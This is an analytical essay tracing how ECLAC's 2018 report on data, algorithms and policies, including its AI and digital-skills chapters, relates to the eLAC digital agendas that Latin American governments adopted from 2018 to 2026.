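In the chapter, Hilbert and Mann advise developing countries to invest heavily in their own AI capacity so that they have some weight in negotiations over global AI governance. They argue that newcomers still have a chance, noting that China published 41,000 papers on AI between 2011 and 2015, compared with 25,000 from the United States, while Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong led in field-weighted citations. These figures are less encouraging than they suggest. The three citation leaders are all rich, and no Latin American country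 appears in either ranking. The figures also reflect the ability to do research, not the ability to pay for training and running large systems.

### What the chapter leaves out

The chapter's concern about first-world data is bias between countries, and the chapter does not discuss systems that treat groups within a country unfairly. The bibliography lists a 2017 *Science* article by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan on human-like biases in software that learns from text, but the chapter never cites it.

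The chapter also does not address accountability. Hilbert and Mann call modern AI "basically a black box" whose results people cannot fully understand, but they do not discuss how a patient might challenge a diagnosis or who would be responsible if it were wrong. Instead, they turn to AlphaGo and what Go players learned from it. The cases also differ on human control. One company's software reads medical scans for US$ 1 each and sends the results to a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis. The developers of Parasight, a malaria test, wanted it to work without expert intervention. Hilbert and Mann point out that a false negative for malaria can be deadly, but do not say when a human should make the final decision.

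The chapter discusses the safety of cars and roads, but not of AI systems themselves. Its only case under the goal on growth and decent work is about raising productivity, and it does not discuss what might happen to the workers.

Its treatment of values is more optimistic than the evidence allows. Hilbert and Mann expect smart machines to learn to understand "global norms" in the coming years, and think that with proper guidance this may well lead to greater moral coherence. The 2020 article goes further, claiming that an AI that has learned that "no one shall be subject to torture" is "already effectively restrained" when it guides decisions. But an AI can know a norm without obeying it, since it can correctly predict that people will condemn an act and still recommend it if its training rewarded something else.

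In the report's introduction, Castillo and colleagues write that rules on personal data would affect AI and, through it, elections and the international balance of power, with autonomous weapons as their example. They then mention the quantity and quality of jobs as something platforms affect. The AI chapter's only remark about elections is that recommendation algorithms have helped to create filter bubbles that influence them, and it does not mention weapons. Neither text contains a policy proposal on any of these subjects.

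Other organizations were discussing these issues around the same time. By July 2018 Best (2018) had drafted an ethics module, *AI, Ethics and Society*, for the International Telecommunication Union, another UN body. USAID, the US government's aid agency, gave development workers a guide to machine learning with sections on malicious use, surveillance bundled with assistance, and why uneven failures matter. Mann and Hilbert filled part of the gap themselves in 2020, citing research on risks to human rights, including the right to a fair hearing when courts use AI and freedom of opinion when platforms use it to moderate posts.

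### Counting courses in seven countries

Investing in AI capacity requires people who can build and adapt AI systems. In the report's chapter on skills, Raúl Katz of Columbia University tried to count the places training such people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Existing statistics covered engineers and scientists but left out people who learned digital skills in business or design courses.

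Katz began with a list of universities and other tertiary institutes in each country and removed those with no diploma in computer science, electrical or electronic engineering, statistics or a similar field. He then searched the rest for courses in robotics and control, AI and machine learning, and big data and analytics. He assigned courses with vague titles to one of these categories, counting "man-machine interaction" as AI and "digital marketing" as big data. He also tried to contact departments directly, but few replied.

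He found 1,611 institutions with training in digital technologies, 52% of the total. They offered 7,938 courses in the advanced subjects:

| Subject | Courses |
|---|---|
| Robotics and control | 2,989 |
| AI and machine learning | 2,815 |
| Big data and analytics | 2,134 |

Brazil and Mexico together had 71% of these courses, so Katz adjusted for size. One of his indices measures courses per million university students. Uruguay, with 101 courses and 130,941 students, scored about 771, or one advanced course for roughly every 1,300 students. Mexico scored highest, with 820, and Argentina lowest, with 355. Uruguay ranks first when courses are compared with total population.

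Argentina's low score may partly reflect how Katz drew up the list. He counted 124 of the 2,239 institutions in the official source because he judged that many of the others were private organizations offering little more than company training. That choice is defensible, but some of the courses he left out might have been as useful as a university class in digital marketing.

A larger problem is that the number of courses is a poor measure of skill, because it doesn't reflect how many students take each course or how up to date the teacher is. Most of these courses were single subjects within general degrees such as electronic engineering. Katz's country figures for formal programmes specifically in the advanced technologies add up to only 194, or 3% of the 6,408 digital programmes he found. He calls the overall supply of training adequate, but he compares the seven countries only with one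 another, so it is hard to tell what standard the supply met.

At Argentina's state-run institutions, the number of students starting engineering courses in information technology and systems fell from 8,723 in 2003 to 4,887 in 2013, while the number of graduates fell less sharply, from 994 to 852. In Chile, by contrast, enrolment in technology courses doubled between 2005 and 2016. Katz reports about 36,000 graduates in engineering and technology for all of Latin America in 2013, but 105,506 in engineering and science for Colombia alone in 2016. The categories differ a little, but the two numbers can hardly both be right.

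Katz recommends action on both demand and supply. To attract students, governments should improve teaching in secondary schools and give computer science the same weight as physics, chemistry and biology. Governments and business associations should tell young people what technical jobs pay and how easy they are to find. Universities should first teach general knowledge, teamwork and the use of technological tools. They should leave specialization to later modules of two or three years, which they could update without rebuilding the whole degree. He also wants closer cooperation between public and private institutions, and new bodies to make education policy that would outlast a change of government.

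These are sensible proposals for producing more programmers, but they do little about the shortage of doctoral programmes that Katz stresses. He found 214 programmes in digital technologies of all kinds, 130 of them in the 20 best-ranked universities of each country. Uruguay had the most for its population, with three. Katz warns that a lack of doctorates could limit research and keep the region dependent on industrialized countries for its digital products, but he does not recommend creating or funding doctoral programmes.

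## From the Cartagena agreement to 2026: what governments adopted

The ministers and officials who received the report on 18 April 2018 already had a draft agenda and adopted the final version two days later. According to CEPAL's *Informe de la Sexta Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2018), the official record, 23 countries took part, with Germany and Spain as observers.

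Mario Cimoli presented the report in the opening session. He told delegates that the region's digital agendas had reached a third generation, and that the region had to move from an Internet of consumption to an Internet of production. It would do this through a regional digital market and technologies such as the Internet of Things, blockchain and artificial intelligence. ECLAC's 2015 paper had made the same argument without blockchain and AI.

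Several of the report's contributors spoke over the three days. Martin Hilbert moderated the panel on emerging technologies, Wilson Peres sat on the digital economy panel, and Raúl Katz gave a keynote on digitalizing production. Google, Telefónica, IBM and Facebook supplied speakers, and McKinsey and Microsoft supplied moderators. The panel on emerging technologies advised governments to regulate prudently and flexibly to avoid holding back innovation, much as the report did for platforms. David Mata, founder of the investment firm Block Bits Capital, argued that any country could play an important part in blockchain, as did the report's chapter on the subject.

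Other speakers wanted firmer rules. The panel on the regional digital market heard a proposal to adopt the European standard for data protection. The panel on regulation discussed the principle that social networks should put users' interests before their own when collecting personal data. In *Informe de viaje y conformidad*, a trip report for Bolivia's electronic government agency, Pinto Esquivel (2018) noted that Brazil asked why the region sent its data through the United States.

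### The 30 objectives of eLAC2020

CEPAL's *Agenda Digital para América Latina y el Caribe (eLAC2020)* (2018) sets out seven areas of action:

| Area | Objectives | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 1–3 | Broadband plans, Internet exchange points, resilience to disasters |
| Digital transformation and digital economy | 4–7 | Small firms, start-ups, venture capital, telework |
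| Regional digital market | 8–9 | Coherent rules, cross-border trade and data flows |
| Digital government | 10–14 | Shared standards, digital identity, open data, procurement |
| Culture, inclusion and digital skills | 15–19 | School curricula, training at work, content in indigenous languages |
| Emerging technologies for sustainable development | 20–22 | Data-driven innovation, new technologies in public services, digital finance |
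| Governance for the information society | 23–30 | Gender equality, cybercrime, privacy, statistics |

The sixth area is closest to the report's subject, but it is short. In Objective 20, governments agreed to promote public policies that draw on "data-driven innovation". In Objective 21, they agreed to encourage "the convergent use of different types of emerging technologies" when they make policy and design digital services. Objective 22 covers digital financial services. None of the 30 objectives mentions artificial intelligence, blockchain or the Internet of Things, and neither does the Cartagena Declaration, the political text by which the conference adopted the agenda.

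The report's main recommendations fared as follows:

| Recommendation in the report | Closest text in eLAC2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build a regional digital market | Objective 8 | Taken up |
| Move to IPv6 | Objective 2 | Taken up |
| Provide more venture capital | Objective 6, on regional funds | Taken up |
| Publish more government data | Objective 13 | Taken up |
| Avoid data localization laws | "Cross-border data flow" in Objective 8 | Softened |
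| Agree common standards for the Internet of Things | Objective 27, on open standards in general | Softened |
| Anonymize sensor data and secure cheap devices | Objective 28, on privacy in general | Softened |
| Use blockchain to trace public money | Objective 14, on digital procurement systems | Softened |
| Set up fintech sandboxes and specialist regulators | An "enabling regulatory framework" in Objective 22 | Softened |
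| Give computer science the weight of other sciences at school | Objective 15, on computational thinking | Softened |
| Give platforms safe harbour and let firms innovate without permission | None | Absent |
| Invest heavily in AI and seek a say in its global governance | None; Objective 25 covers only Internet governance | Absent |

Governments adopted items that would fit almost any digital agenda, and ECLAC had proposed the regional digital market three years earlier. They made the advice specific to the 2018 report less detailed or left it out. General wording leaves the room for disagreement that governments as different as Cuba's and Chile's need, and "emerging technologies" can cover whatever comes next. But it also makes the objectives easy to meet, since a ministry that tried out one chatbot and one sensor network could reasonably claim to have met Objective 21. Under Objective 1,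 countries should have broadband plans with concrete and measurable targets, but the agenda itself contains no numerical targets.

The governments took a firmer position on personal data than the report, whose chapter on the Internet of Things had warned against taking privacy rules too far. In the Declaration, they rejected the unauthorized collection and misuse of personal data by any public or private body, and agreed to cooperate on the highest standards of protection. ECLAC's press release *Countries of Latin America and the Caribbean Commit* (2018) quotes Colombia's minister, David Luna, promising at the close of the meeting that states would work together to make respect for personal data a reality.

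That press release is unreliable on the rest of the agenda. It reports that the countries agreed to strengthen big data analysis and to develop "viable alternatives for local and community access to networks". Neither commitment is in the final text, so ECLAC's press office may have worked from an earlier draft.

### Whether the report shaped the agenda

On the first day Luna praised "the agenda that ECLAC is forging", which he said was contained in *Data, algorithms and policies*, according to ECLAC's *Twenty Three Latin American and Caribbean Countries Meet in Colombia* (2018). His remark is the best evidence that a minister saw the report as the basis of the agenda, but he may have been describing the draft agenda instead. He valued the document for covering culture, government, inclusion, technologies, the market and digital governance, which are nearly the headings of eLAC2020 and match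 the report's seven chapters poorly.

The dates also suggest that the report did not greatly influence what governments adopted. Governments had agreed on a preliminary version of eLAC2020 at a meeting in Santiago from 7 to 9 August 2017, eight months before ECLAC published the report. Some of the report's evidence did not exist at the time of that meeting, since ECLAC sent its fintech questionnaire to regulators in early 2018 and Mann and Hilbert dated their AI paper March 2018. ECLAC's *Draft Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2018) was also ready before the conference. Its catalogue record dates it 13 April and shows that it entered the repository on 16 April.

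At the opening of the Santiago meeting, Alicia Bárcena named five gaps for the region to close: infrastructure, innovation based on big data, the digitalization of production, training in digital skills, and the coordination of digital and cybersecurity policies (ECLAC, *Países de América Latina y el Caribe iniciaron proceso de discusión*, 2017). One panel was on data-based innovation and another on the industrial Internet. Objective 20 therefore echoes language that ECLAC was using well before the report came out.

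The origin of the area on emerging technologies is harder to trace. Colombia proposed four themes in Santiago: connectivity, the digital economy, digital government and the digital ecosystem. Emerging technologies was added then or in the following months, plausibly by ECLAC officials, who were the agenda's technical secretariat and were writing a report on the same subject. If so, the agenda and the report resemble each other because the same people worked on both, and ministers need not have read the report.

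CEPAL's record mentions "Data, algorithms and policies" once, when Cimoli presents it. The panel summaries do not refer to the report, and the record covers the adoption of the agenda in one sentence. The Declaration thanks ECLAC for its work as secretariat but does not name the report, although ECLAC's *Resolutions*, the conference web page for the two decisions, lists it beside them as the main document. Such official summaries leave a lot out, so delegates may have used the report in unrecorded conversations.

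Pinto Esquivel saw some of the negotiation from inside. The agenda reached the delegates with its objectives already drafted and sorted into areas. When Bolivia's proposals started arguments, the secretariat sent the interested delegations to another room to agree on wording. Pinto Esquivel recounts that some proposals failed and others helped improve the text, and comparing his list with the final documents suggests what happened to a few of them. Bolivia wanted to promote the "decolonization" of knowledge and technology, while the Declaration recognizes the "democratization" of access to digital technologies. Bolivia also wanted to stop companies and intelligence agencies from monetizing users' data or using it indiscriminately, but Objective 28 covers only improper and unauthorized use, which would leave a company free to sell data once its users had clicked "accept". The final documents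 also leave out two phrases Bolivia asked for: "free software", as a way to develop technology with sovereignty, and respect for "technological sovereignty" in public digital services.

Civil society groups also had some success. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of Internet rights organizations, took part as an observer. Julián Casasbuenas, a member of its board, listed recommendations that governments had taken into account, including spectrum management that reaches remote areas, reusable software components, content in indigenous languages, gender equality, open standards and privacy. Each has a counterpart among the 30 objectives. His colleague Pablo Viollier, of the Chilean group Derechos Digitales, called the results mixed. He welcomed the Declaration's emphasis on privacy and on participation by everyone concerned, but objected that no civil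 society representative had been a main speaker in the plenary sessions. The list of keynote speakers supports his objection. It includes two Colombian officials, a consultant, a professor and three people from companies, one of them Facebook.

Bolivia and APC were judging their own success, so their accounts need some caution, but they do link particular proposals to particular wording. Neither the conference record nor Pinto Esquivel's account links the report to the wording in this way, so the case for its influence rests on its resemblance to what governments adopted.

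### How AI entered the agenda

Brazil had offered to host the next conference in 2020, but governments met online that November, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and adopted eLAC2022. ECLAC slides from around that time divide the history of national digital agendas into phases, from computers in schools through broadband plans to the coordinated use of new industrial technologies. The pandemic then created a sudden need for telework, remote health care and online government. It also made older problems urgent again, because children without a connection at home could not follow lessons.

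Ministers met in person in Montevideo from 16 to 18 November 2022 and agreed on eLAC2024. ECLAC's main document for the meeting, *Un camino digital para el desarrollo sostenible* (2022), opened with a chapter on the global changes that digitalization was driving. Artificial intelligence became the subject of one of the eLAC2024 working groups, alongside connectivity, cybercrime and the digital economy.

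OpenAI released ChatGPT 12 days after the Montevideo conference ended, and by the next one AI had moved to the centre. ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025) covers the meeting in Santiago on 7 and 8 November 2024, where 22 of the region's countries took part and adopted eLAC2026. The new agenda had 38 objectives. Its third section had the title "Innovation, emerging technologies and artificial intelligence for sustainable development", and all six objectives there mentioned AI by name:

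| Objective | What governments agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 10 | Set ethical rules for AI that protect rights, secure models and reduce bias |
| 11 | Use AI in health, education, the environment and important industries |
| 12 | Pay for AI research and training, and adapt solutions to local needs |
| 13 | Take part in global and regional initiatives on AI |
| 14 | Encourage emerging technologies, including AI |
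| 15 | Share software, data and AI models on open standards |

Objectives 12 and 13 resemble Hilbert and Mann's 2018 advice to build local capacity and gain a voice in global negotiations, but they also had more recent causes. UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, told the Santiago conference that it was the first universal agreement on artificial intelligence. Governments would probably have included AI in their agenda without the 2018 report.

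eLAC2026 also covers several subjects that the report had neglected. Objective 10 includes bias and the security of models. Objective 26 is about helping workers cope with technological change, and in Objective 22 governments agreed to design rules "that prevent monopolistic practices", where Cruz had mostly recommended light regulation. Under Objective 19 they would develop computing capacity to strengthen "digital sovereignty", a close relative of the phrase that Bolivia had failed to get into eLAC2020. Blockchain, to which the report had given a whole chapter, is missing from all 38 objectives. The examples of emerging technologies in Objective 14 are the Internet of Things, artificial intelligence and quantum computing.

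The weaknesses of the earlier agendas remained. None of the objectives has a numerical target. Objective 10 mentions transparency and the rule of law, but does not specify who should be responsible for an AI system's mistake or how a person might challenge one. But the governments wanted to be more practical. They added "digital transformation" to the conference's name, and the title of ECLAC's *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects* (2024) reflects the change of emphasis. ECLAC also launched a "policy lab", where officials and technical experts could try out policies together.

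### Citations, indices and monitoring

ECLAC's later work drew on the 2018 report only occasionally. The economics database IDEAS lists eight works that cite it, three of them ECLAC publications. Two, from 2021, covered foreign investment and decent work for platform workers. The third, from 2022, covered data marketplaces and free competition, and was co-written by Georgina Núñez, whose work on competition is barely reflected in the report's advice on platforms. The other five came from outside the region's policy circles and dealt with manufacturing in Africa and in central and eastern Europe, and with currency trading. Databases of this kind miss many citations, so eight is a minimum, but it is a small number for the main document of a ministerial conference.

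ECLAC's position paper for the 2024 conference focused much more on AI than its predecessor did. ECLAC's *Overcoming Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) includes preliminary figures on how AI affects economic growth and the labour market, and advises countries on making their digital strategies more effective. Hilbert and Mann had left out the effects on the labour market. The "traps" in the title are low growth, high inequality and weak institutions.

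Hilbert and Mann used snowball sampling to look for promising uses of AI. ECLAC now has a more systematic tool, the Latin American AI index, which Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence leads. The first edition, in 2023, measured how well prepared countries were, and the second covered more countries. The third, ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2025), covers 19 countries, with Chile, Brazil and Uruguay in the lead. A minister can learn from such an index that a neighbour has more researchers or a better strategy. But it measures preparation more than results, so a country could rise in the ranking while its clinics and small firms got little benefit.

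Monitoring of the agenda has improved since Patiño and colleagues had to use Wikipedia for their data on television standards. CEPAL's Digital Development Observatory, described in slides from April (CEPAL, 2026), covers 33 countries and has more than 83 indicators, 15 of them on AI. Some series go back over ten years. The same slides list studies of AI governance and of "data embassies", which store a country's data abroad under its own law.

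Better statistics still do not show what the agenda has achieved. When Uruguay's Virginia Pardo reported to the 2024 conference on progress under eLAC2024, she cited the working groups, a new committee to assess implementation, and the launch of the observatory. ECLAC's account of its follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society similarly lists a seminar on cross-border electronic commerce, a study of broadband in the Mercosur trade bloc, and an annual school on digital transformation. These activities may all be useful, but they do not show whether eLAC has made an internet connection any cheaper for, say, a family in rural Honduras.

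### São Paulo, December 2026

Brazil finally hosted the conference in São Paulo, where governments adopted eLAC2028 on 2 December 2026. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) gives the number of countries as 24 and reports that Brazil took over the presidency. Artificial intelligence is now part of the agenda's name, which is the Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), a Deutsche Welle story, reports 36 objectives on AI infrastructure and the economic and social changes AI brings.

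ECLAC brought five documents to São Paulo, on how the region can capture value from AI, how its companies are adopting AI, high-performance computing, digital skills, and the results of eLAC2026. AI was the main subject of at least three of them, whereas in 2018 it was the subject of the last chapter of one report.

The complaint behind them has hardly changed since 2015, when Peres wrote that the region bought digital technology but produced little of it. La Estrella de Panamá describes the aim of the new agenda as moving from consuming technology to producing value. But ECLAC's proposed remedy has become more selective. Hilbert and Mann wanted developing countries to invest heavily in their own AI capacity. Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive development, argued in São Paulo that Latin America does not need to be present at every stage of the AI supply chain. He thinks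 it could become a power in applications that raise productivity, such as in farming, and could attract data centres with its cheap, clean energy. This plan is more realistic for countries that cannot afford to train the largest models, but it leaves them dependent on those who train them.

Llinás's answer to that dependence is digital sovereignty, which TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026) identifies as the agenda's priority. He means that governments should be able to make informed purchases, use several suppliers, and avoid being tied to any one of them. He also wants countries that host data centres to have some control over the data inside, rather than only providing the land.

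The 2018 report advised governments against requiring firms to keep data within national borders. Llinás did not call for such laws, and a government can gain some control without them, through contracts or data embassies. Still, the emphasis has moved a long way towards the position of IT for Change, which in 2018 objected to foreign companies extracting data from poor countries and leaving little behind. Llinás also wants the region to speak "with a single voice" in international forums on AI, despite its governments' ideological differences. A shared agenda makes that easier, but each government can still buy AI and negotiate over it alone.
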